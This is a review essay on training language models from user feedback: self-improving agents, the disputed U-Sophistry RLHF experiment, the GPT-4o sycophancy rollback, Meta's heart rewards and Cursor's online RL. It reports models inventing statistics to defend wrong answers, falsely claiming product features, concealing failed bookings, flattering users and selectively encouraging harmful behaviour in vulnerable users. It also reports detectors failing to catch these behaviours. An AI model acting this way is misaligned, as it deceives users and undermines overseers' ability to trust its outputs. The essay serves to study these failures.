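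Telecom scores fell with both judges. False lessons can't be the main reason, because the larger model's score fell from 32% to 10% even when every lesson was correct. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, because the agent succeeded at them more often. Training on what it already did well may have narrowed its skills. Telecom was the only domain in the study that the agents never practised, and the popular claim would predict a gain there. But Kongsilp did not test a more balanced mix of lessons or an untrained agent over the same 30 days. The tests were also small, with 20 airline tasks and 40 in each other domain, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about 10 points as noise. The fall in telecom is larger than that, but the larger model's fall in retail is not.

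### Failed lessons and final scores

In the 97 shopping runs pooled for Kongsilp's main statistic, runs with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly opposite.

This figure overstates how well failed lessons explain the decline. None of the runs judged by the true outcome had failed lessons, and they all scored 60 to 63. Without those runs, the correlation weakens to −0.61. Among self-judging agents alone, the share of failed lessons barely distinguished good runs from bad ones. The correlation is also partly circular, as Kongsilp acknowledges. A collapsed agent produces only failures, so any lessons it accepts afterwards must be failed attempts. A high share of failed lessons is therefore a result of the collapse as well as a cause of it.

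The first night provides better evidence because all the agents started with about the same skill, and a later collapse can't have caused that night's false lessons. Of the 20 shopping runs that used one of the readers, seven accepted a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and one that never received a lesson ended at 6.

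This comparison is still not an experiment, because Kongsilp did not randomly choose which runs received a false lesson. A reader that makes a mistake on the first night may also make more mistakes later. The effect of a false lesson also depends on how many good lessons the agent receives. The readers supplied at most six on the first night, so one mistake could dominate the training. In self-judging runs, 17% to 47% of lessons over two weeks were failures, yet those agents improved during the first week.

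### Learning from what users say

Kongsilp's reader reduces each reaction to a verdict, but a complaint often describes what went wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether that content helps, using logs of real conversations with chatbots. They had GPT-4o-mini use complaints to rewrite the answers that prompted them, then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the rewritten answers. The table shows Vicuna's results with conversations from WildChat, one of the two sets of logs.

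| Answers used to train Vicuna | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Its answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Its answers revised to address the complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. As a control, the same stronger model answered random prompts without any user feedback. This control did best on WildBench for both Vicuna and Mistral, so the gains there came from copying a better model. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess users' unspoken wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely.

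Praise was no more reliable. Training Vicuna to favour answers that users had praised over those they had criticised lowered its WildBench score. Positive feedback was rare in the logs, and some of it came from people who had got the model to produce something harmful.

GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, and it may have missed some of the improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to revise them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with simulated feedback and 86.3% without it. A stronger Gemini model then compared the two revisions. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the stronger model chose that revision 54.6% of the time and otherwise chose the one that was still wrong or called a tie.

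That result weakens Liu and colleagues' negative finding but doesn't overturn it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the feedback, and the feedback in their main test included how to correct the error. With feedback that indicated only that something was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's gain shrank to 3.4 points. They also used a model to classify complaints from real conversations, and only 47.9% were classified as reasons to change the answer for everyone. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the original recipe was not wrong.

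*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. Its method splits each user message into points and sorts them into three groups. Points that any good answer must satisfy, such as factual corrections, change the model's default behaviour. Optional preferences train a second adapter that suggests changes only where they seem relevant. The method ignores everything else, including unrelated requests.

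With simulated feedback, the method raised the average score of one 8-billion-parameter model on new tasks from 49.2 to 55.9. A method that learned from each message as a whole reached only 49.6. With feedback from real conversations, a 14-billion-parameter model followed instructions better, but its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning did not change. In a separate test, scores rose after each of two rounds of simulated feedback. But the second round used new tasks, so the second increase may have come from the additional data rather than from reactions to the updated model.

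This approach would probably avoid the false lessons in Kongsilp's shop, because thanking an agent for trying doesn't identify anything to change. The model that sorts the comments can't independently check them, so the approach would not protect against a customer who confidently asks for the wrong correction.

Models can also learn directly from outcomes, without a user having to notice them. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games that showed whether each move was legal and whether the player had reached the goal. The models wrote down what they had learned, and training then built those notes into their parameters. Success on 128 new game maps increased over successive rounds, including for the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that got worse at customer service. The tasks, training methods and number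 of rounds all differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that visible outcomes caused the different results. But the game results show that a model this small can keep its gains through repeated updates.

### Simulated and real users

Kongsilp's results need confirmation with real people. The same person designed the shop's users and the reader that interpreted them, and the instructions for labelling the third version's training data included an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's goodbye. The third version's success in the shop is therefore not an independent test. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and larger models might judge their own work better. Kongsilp is the sole author and is affiliated with Decentralized Science, Inc., which funded the work and owns the intellectual property. The code and data are public, so others can check the analysis.

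Simulated feedback can also be unrealistically informative. Li, Pan and colleagues had a language model assess whether users' first reactions were relevant, specific and useful enough to act on. The model rated the feedback fully usable in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks from real conversations. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the difference. Kongsilp's simulated shoppers were deliberately vaguer than those simulated users, but nobody has measured how closely their mix of praise, complaints and polite goodbyes matches that of real customers. If praise is as rare as in the logs that Liu and colleagues studied, an agent that waits for clear approval might have even fewer lessons.

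## Does training on approval teach models to make wrong answers convincing? A disputed experiment

Kongsilp's simulated customers could not see the database, so they thanked an agent for bookings it had got wrong. A model trained on that kind of approval might repeat its mistakes and, worse, learn to present them in ways that people find harder to catch.

To test for this, Wen and colleagues compared human verdicts with an answer key before and after a single pass of RLHF. They published the results in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Other researchers had already deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead people. Their new claim was that ordinary RLHF has this effect without anyone intending it, and they named the effect "U-Sophistry" (U for unintended). Critics have since found serious faults in the experiment.

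### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, which asks questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Of the four answer options for each question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted the most readers. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to choose an option and argue for it. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection.

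The team trained two versions of the reading policy, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. The general one was trained on about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies.

No large set of human verdicts existed for the programming task, so the team based the reward on the judges' habits. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, even if it failed all the others. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two human judges correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49). It is a reasonable stand-in for a hurried judge, but only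 the two reading set-ups used a reward learned from human feedback.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. The team had dropped applicants who did badly in a trial, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Judges had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They rated, in steps of 25%, how confident they were that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict on a reading question earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so the judges had a reason to look for errors.

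### More approval, same accuracy

The table shows the results for the 250 questions sampled for each task.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

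Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result as a case study.

The false positive rate counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the team's sampling method would have left about 100 of these in each set-up. With that many, each rise has a standard error of about seven points, so increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The programming result is the least secure because it depends on only ten judges. Nine of them made more mistakes after the model was trained, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.003 in both reading set-ups.

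The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both times. With the trained model's programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. On reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing and left judges unsure. So whether reinforcement learning makes errors persuasive depends on what it rewards.

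### How the wrong answers changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its early inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones looked authoritative. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations, and a judge agreed because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained model also argued for one option throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from one option to the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

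Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions.

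Some of this could happen without the model learning anything about persuasion, because if training removes the mistakes that are easiest to see, the remaining ones will be harder to find. The invented statistics are harder to explain this way. Either way, people relying on the output face errors that are hard to spot. Developers might miss them too, since they often check a model by reading a few of its outputs. Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector that looks for signs of flawed programs in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but on their own model it did little better than guessing.

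### Stories that the models never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the most detailed challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted in December 2025 and later included in ICLR's 2026 blog post track. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they re-ran its code, the trained reading model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The model that Wen and colleagues released as the starting point for RLHF already answered B 88.5% of the time.

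A possible explanation is in the code, which gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story during training, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, both options and the policy's argument, but none of the story.

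A policy that can't work out the answer can only guess, and a reward model without the story has no direct way to distinguish a true argument from a false one that sounds equally good. The policy therefore had little chance of raising its reward by answering correctly more often, but it could do so by making its arguments more convincing. This makes the lack of improvement in correctness on the reading task much less surprising.

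The control trained on true correctness complicates this explanation. If it used the same shortened stories, which Wen and colleagues do not specify, the policy must have found useful clues in them or in the answer options. That is possible, because GPT-4o had to judge whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously, and a story can make one option more likely without doing so. The policy may therefore have had room to improve in ways that the uninformed reward models never encouraged.

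### The re-run with full stories

Chandna and colleagues repeated the set-up with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This meant replacing Llama 2, which is limited to 4,096 tokens, with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy chose first and argued afterwards. The reward model's new prompt included a notice that the policy's quotations would be marked to show whether they matched the story word for word, which directly counters invented evidence.

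Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the proxy reward also rose. The same kind of training had previously left accuracy flat.

The policy started at 49%, about what guessing would produce, even though it now had the whole story. Chandna and colleagues attribute this low start mainly to limited fine-tuning before RLHF. Early in training, the policy also sometimes reached its length limit before giving an answer, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish its responses rather than from better reading.

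To isolate the effect of the stories, the team kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories from the reward model's input and shortened them again for the policy. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so the large gain depended on the full stories. However, the pattern the team calls reward hacking, in which accuracy falls while the proxy reward rises, did not return. This contradicts their summary's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The new model or prompts must also have mattered, but the team did not test them separately.

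This partial re-run also leaves the original claim open. The proxy reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, much as approval rose in the original experiment without a gain in correctness. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have no false positive rate for any of their models, and we don't know whether the arguments became more convincing to people.

Even the policy that reached 72% accuracy could have produced more convincing errors. If its false positive rate had risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment, then out of 100 questions, judges would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong answers before training and 20 of the 28 after it. Each mistake would have been harder to catch, but judges would have accepted slightly fewer mistakes overall because the model made fewer.

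The critique is also narrower than its title suggests. It re-runs only one of the three set-ups, citing a limited computing budget. It accepts that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in live products trained on user feedback. It questions whether this experiment shows how often it happens with annotator feedback.

The critics found that the code for the task-specific reward model also left out the stories, but they did not test a corrected version. In the programming task, the limit on input length truncated 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions. A limit of 384 tokens on the answer might also have led the policy to write dense code, which would be harder to read for reasons unrelated to the judges' weaknesses. But the rest of the descriptions were complete, and the reward came from running real tests. The programming result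 is therefore the part of the original evidence least affected by the critique, although its reward was designed by hand.

### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues report that the original team said they deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, in which people have too little time to check a long article. The paper's first author also pointed out that the human judges in the earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either.

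In a longer reply, the team added that they had never prompted the model to deceive, given it deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They said shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They stand by the word "unintended" but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The defence is stronger for the reward model than for the policy. Three minutes is too short to read 3,700 words, so even the paper's own judges could not have read most passages in full. But they had the passage in front of them and could search it for a quotation. The judges in the debate study could see which quotations had been verified, and some also heard an opposing argument. The reward models in the original experiment had none of this help. The judges' lack of time also doesn't explain why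 the policy saw so little of the story.

The original paper describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and doesn't mention the shortened stories. An appendix table omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy, although the policy received part of it. Readers could not have worked out from the table what each model received.

### Confident wording

Apart from the disputed reading results, a study that involved no new training supports the claim that judges tend to accept errors stated confidently. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* takes answers written in different tones and compares the share in which crowdworkers found factual errors with the share in which the researchers found them by carefully checking a sample.

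| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups put the outputs in opposite orders. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs of each kind, so the difference between their 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% could not. The instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but this was evidently not enough.

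When a separate group scored overall quality, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. More assertive outputs got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward a confident tone.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2's chat model, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same quality score. Command had learned from preference scores by a different method, but the two also had different base models and training data, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary.

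### Judges who can check

If the problem is that judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones, giving them better information should reduce it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of features for three products, but the customer couldn't. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and gave the feedback.

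The researchers scored each purchase by its real value to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest available price for one, divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 for a suitable television when the lowest price was $400 scored 0.8.

When the simulated customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The assistant learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customer gave feedback after learning the outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real value both rose.

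This experiment avoids one of the main faults in the reading task, because the assistant always had the correct information. Training on uninformed approval still made it less truthful. The effect also extended beyond shopping. On TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks not used in training, Liang and colleagues found that immediate feedback made the models worse than they were before training, while feedback after the outcome made them better.

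The obvious weakness is that the training feedback came from a language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. The team also ran a study with real people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when using the assistant trained on delayed feedback. This supports the remedy, but the assistant had still learned from simulated customers.

Real judges benefit from better information, at least when that information is evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time. An automatic fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences for which its confidence was lowest. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them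 search results and relevant quotations raised it to 91.3%.

When people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. Evidence also stopped helping as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to make their judgements worse. That is a concern for repeated rounds of feedback, where annotators may do the same work for weeks. The study shows how to improve people's judgements, but Jain and colleagues did not train a model on them, so it does not show how a model would respond.

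Accurate quotations can also mislead if they are chosen selectively. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted relevant evidence did not make people more likely to accept a fact-checking system's wrong advice. But the researchers warn that evidence chosen selectively or taken out of context could be highly persuasive. The trained reading model used evidence this way when it picked real passages from a story to support a wrong answer. Checking that the quotations were word-for-word would not catch this. A judge would need to see enough of the story to know what the model had left out.

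The training results differ mainly in what the policy and the source of its reward could know.

| Training set-up | Could the policy find the right answer? | Could the reward source check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, original experiment | Rarely | No | Correctness flat, false positives up |
| Programming, original experiment | Usually had the full problem | Only with two easy tests | Correctness flat, false positives up |
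| Shopping, feedback before the outcome | Yes | No | Real value down |
| Shopping, feedback after the outcome | Yes | Yes | Real value up |
| Reading, re-run with full stories | Yes | Yes | Correctness up, false positives not measured |

In each case, performance improved only when the source of the reward could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The set-ups differ too much in other ways to prove that this was the cause. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one on verdicts from people with time and evidence and the other on verdicts from people without them. The same new judges would then be used to measure both copies' false positive rates. The test would also need several rounds, because the original results all come from a single pass and new labels can correct a mistake only if the judges notice it.

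## Ratings and reactions from live products

Wen and colleagues paid their judges to look for errors, whereas people using a product give most of their feedback while doing something else, for example by clicking a thumbs-up, accepting a suggestion or making a purchase. Companies can collect these signals from millions of people at little cost, but the signals measure different things.

| Signal | What it measures | A bad output that would still score well |
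|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | Liking | A friendly reply that contains a false fact |
| Accepted code suggestion | Acceptance | A line that the programmer deletes a minute later |
| Code left in the file | Persistence | A bug that nobody has noticed yet |
| Purchase | Choice among the products shown | A coat that the buyer later returns |
| Passed tests | Correctness, as far as the tests go | A program that fails on an untested input |

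Almost all published results from live products are the companies' own claims. Outsiders have not replicated them and mostly can't, because the logs and often the models are private.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

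OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, so the case is a clear example of a later round of training making a model worse, at least in this respect.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes its combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

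An invented example shows how adding a signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and two points higher on user ratings. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the flattering answer is 0.7 points behind overall. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour it.

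This account doesn't prove that the ratings alone caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that several may have contributed to the problem together. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares two otherwise identical models, one trained with the ratings and one without, which would settle the question. OpenAI also gave no accuracy scores for the versions before and after the update, so it is unclear whether the updated model made more factual errors or was mainly more flattering.

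OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its offline tests generally looked good, as did a small A/B test that compared the reactions of users who received the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

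The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the training had just rewarded the model for good ratings. If users like flattery, a more flattering model should do well on such a test. An independent check has to measure something the training did not reward. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy in its launch process and treat it as a reason to block a release.

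### Sycophancy and the preferences behind it

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use "sycophancy" to mean a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One test measured whether the assistants were consistent under pushback. The researchers replied to each answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer.

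GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%, with the other three assistants in between. These figures include changes to answers that were wrong at first, but the assistants switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by an average of 27% across six sets of questions. The pattern was similar when Sharma and colleagues counted only answers that the assistant had said it was at least 95% confident in. One set of reasoning problems was an exception, because explaining its answer again sometimes helped a model find its mistake.

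The assistants also deferred to users who had not challenged them. When a user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure, accuracy fell, with the largest drop, 27%, for Llama 2.

The team examined 15,000 of Anthropic's published comparisons to find out whether human preferences reward this behaviour. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The team then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

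Three years later, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) questioned how much that result explains. Agreeing with a user isn't a fault if the user is right, so they classified users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and looked at which answers people had preferred in each case.

In Anthropic's comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena's user votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate.

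That conclusion fits the annotators better than the users. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships and 14.2 points for valid factual claims. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The three collections contain different conversations, so the type of rater may not be the only cause. But Chatbot Arena's voters are the closest of the three groups to the people who press thumbs-up in a product, and they rewarded unwarranted agreement most.

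The effect of a small preference can also grow as training continues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed this with automatic judges. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model with judges instructed to prioritise either a value or its opposite. The difference in unwarranted agreement between the two groups was 0.3 points after 10 training steps and 3.0 after 1,000. When they chose values at random, the effect went in both directions. The experiment used no human ratings, which means that sycophancy in a product needn't come from its users.

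Neither study shows that human feedback is the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, including a tendency to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. That tendency decreased in a separate test, where they used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The reward model's effect therefore depended on how they used it as well as on the preferences it had learned.

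### Sycophancy in models from 2025 and 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree when it shouldn't. They sent these to 14 models, most from 2025 or 2026, and measured how often each endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The rates ran from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. Human feedback is a standard part of training such assistants, so the lowest rates suggest that this feedback does not have to make a model sycophantic.

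Models also gave in more often to users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2% of messages) than to those who seemed open to it (14.0%). Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate by 7.0 points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse, and it means two people who ask the same question may not get equally honest answers.

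These results can't show whether assistants have improved since 2023, because the two studies used different tests. The 2026 rates also come from invented users' messages, which were written to provoke sycophancy, so they don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary conversations. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels in about 92% of the cases the team checked.

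### Training on hearts

OpenAI has not published the details of its thumbs-up reward, but Meta has published a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love Reactions", the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the product in the second week, which is a commercial reason with no direct connection to accuracy.

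Researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart reaction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for each version had a 0.95 correlation with the change in hearts when that version went live. The researchers then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

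| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts were 9.7% and 28%. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the smaller one runs from less than 1% to nearly 19%. Both increases are small in absolute terms, because more than 99.8% of messages still received no heart.

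Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as percentages, 4% and 16%. The difference in points is easier to interpret because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry reward model. If every answer from the third version scored 0.25 points lower than the first version's, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the first version's answer about 56% of the time.

The model had also learned to say goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

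In the four-round simulation, overoptimisation involved a reward model that scored unfamiliar answers incorrectly. Meta's reward model, by contrast, correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The problem was that a heart measures liking, so predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed it.

Users gave hearts to factual answers that they believed were correct, but Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. They expected it to improve only tone and style. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where there is often no correct answer. The published comparison covers only one round, with no new reward model trained on reactions to the more affectionate versions, so it can't show what would happen if Meta repeated the cycle.

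### Users who are easily influenced

Average ratings can hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by language models. After each round, they used KTO to train the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

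In one setting, the model tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to conceal the failure. It claimed that the booking had succeeded, or sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. User reactions could also mislead Kongsilp's agents, which could learn to repeat a failure when users politely thanked them.

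In another setting, users talked to the model as if it were a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Williams and colleagues varied the share of users who would reward such encouragement. Even when that share was only 2%, the model learned to identify those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

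Such behaviour is hard to detect from averages. If a model gave harmful advice to that 2% and to nobody else, a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two examples, and would have a 13% chance of finding none. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored about the same as before training, and some scored better.

The team tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

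The simulation probably makes this kind of targeting easier than it would be in a real product. The researchers gave the vulnerable users traits that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, so the model had a clear clue. Real users may give weaker clues and less predictable ratings, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of their settings are unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted deception, but not how common the problem is in live products. The models in the 2026 tests also changed their answers according to the user's profile, which is a reason to take the problem seriously.

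### Accepted code

Programmers have a stronger reason than chat users to notice mistakes, because bad code may fail when they run it. Many use an assistant that suggests the next few words or lines, which they can accept with one keystroke.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its suggestion model on these decisions. Shomil Jain reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the release to September 2025. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases new versions throughout the day to collect data on how users respond. This feedback cycle is much faster than the weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta.

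The two percentages nearly cancel out, so users would accept about as many suggestions as before. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new model would make 790 and users would accept about 253, because the acceptance rate would be 28% higher (32% instead of 25%). The model could have raised its acceptance rate by learning to withhold suggestions that users were likely to reject, without writing better code. Fewer interruptions help programmers, but they aren't evidence that the suggestions became more accurate.

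Cursor later extended the method from single suggestions to whole tasks. According to the news article *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, the company announced in March 2026 that it was training Composer, its coding agent, on live user responses. Cursor also evaluates new versions with a test called CursorBench. A separate test is especially important for an agent because a user who accepts a long series of changes may not have read them all.

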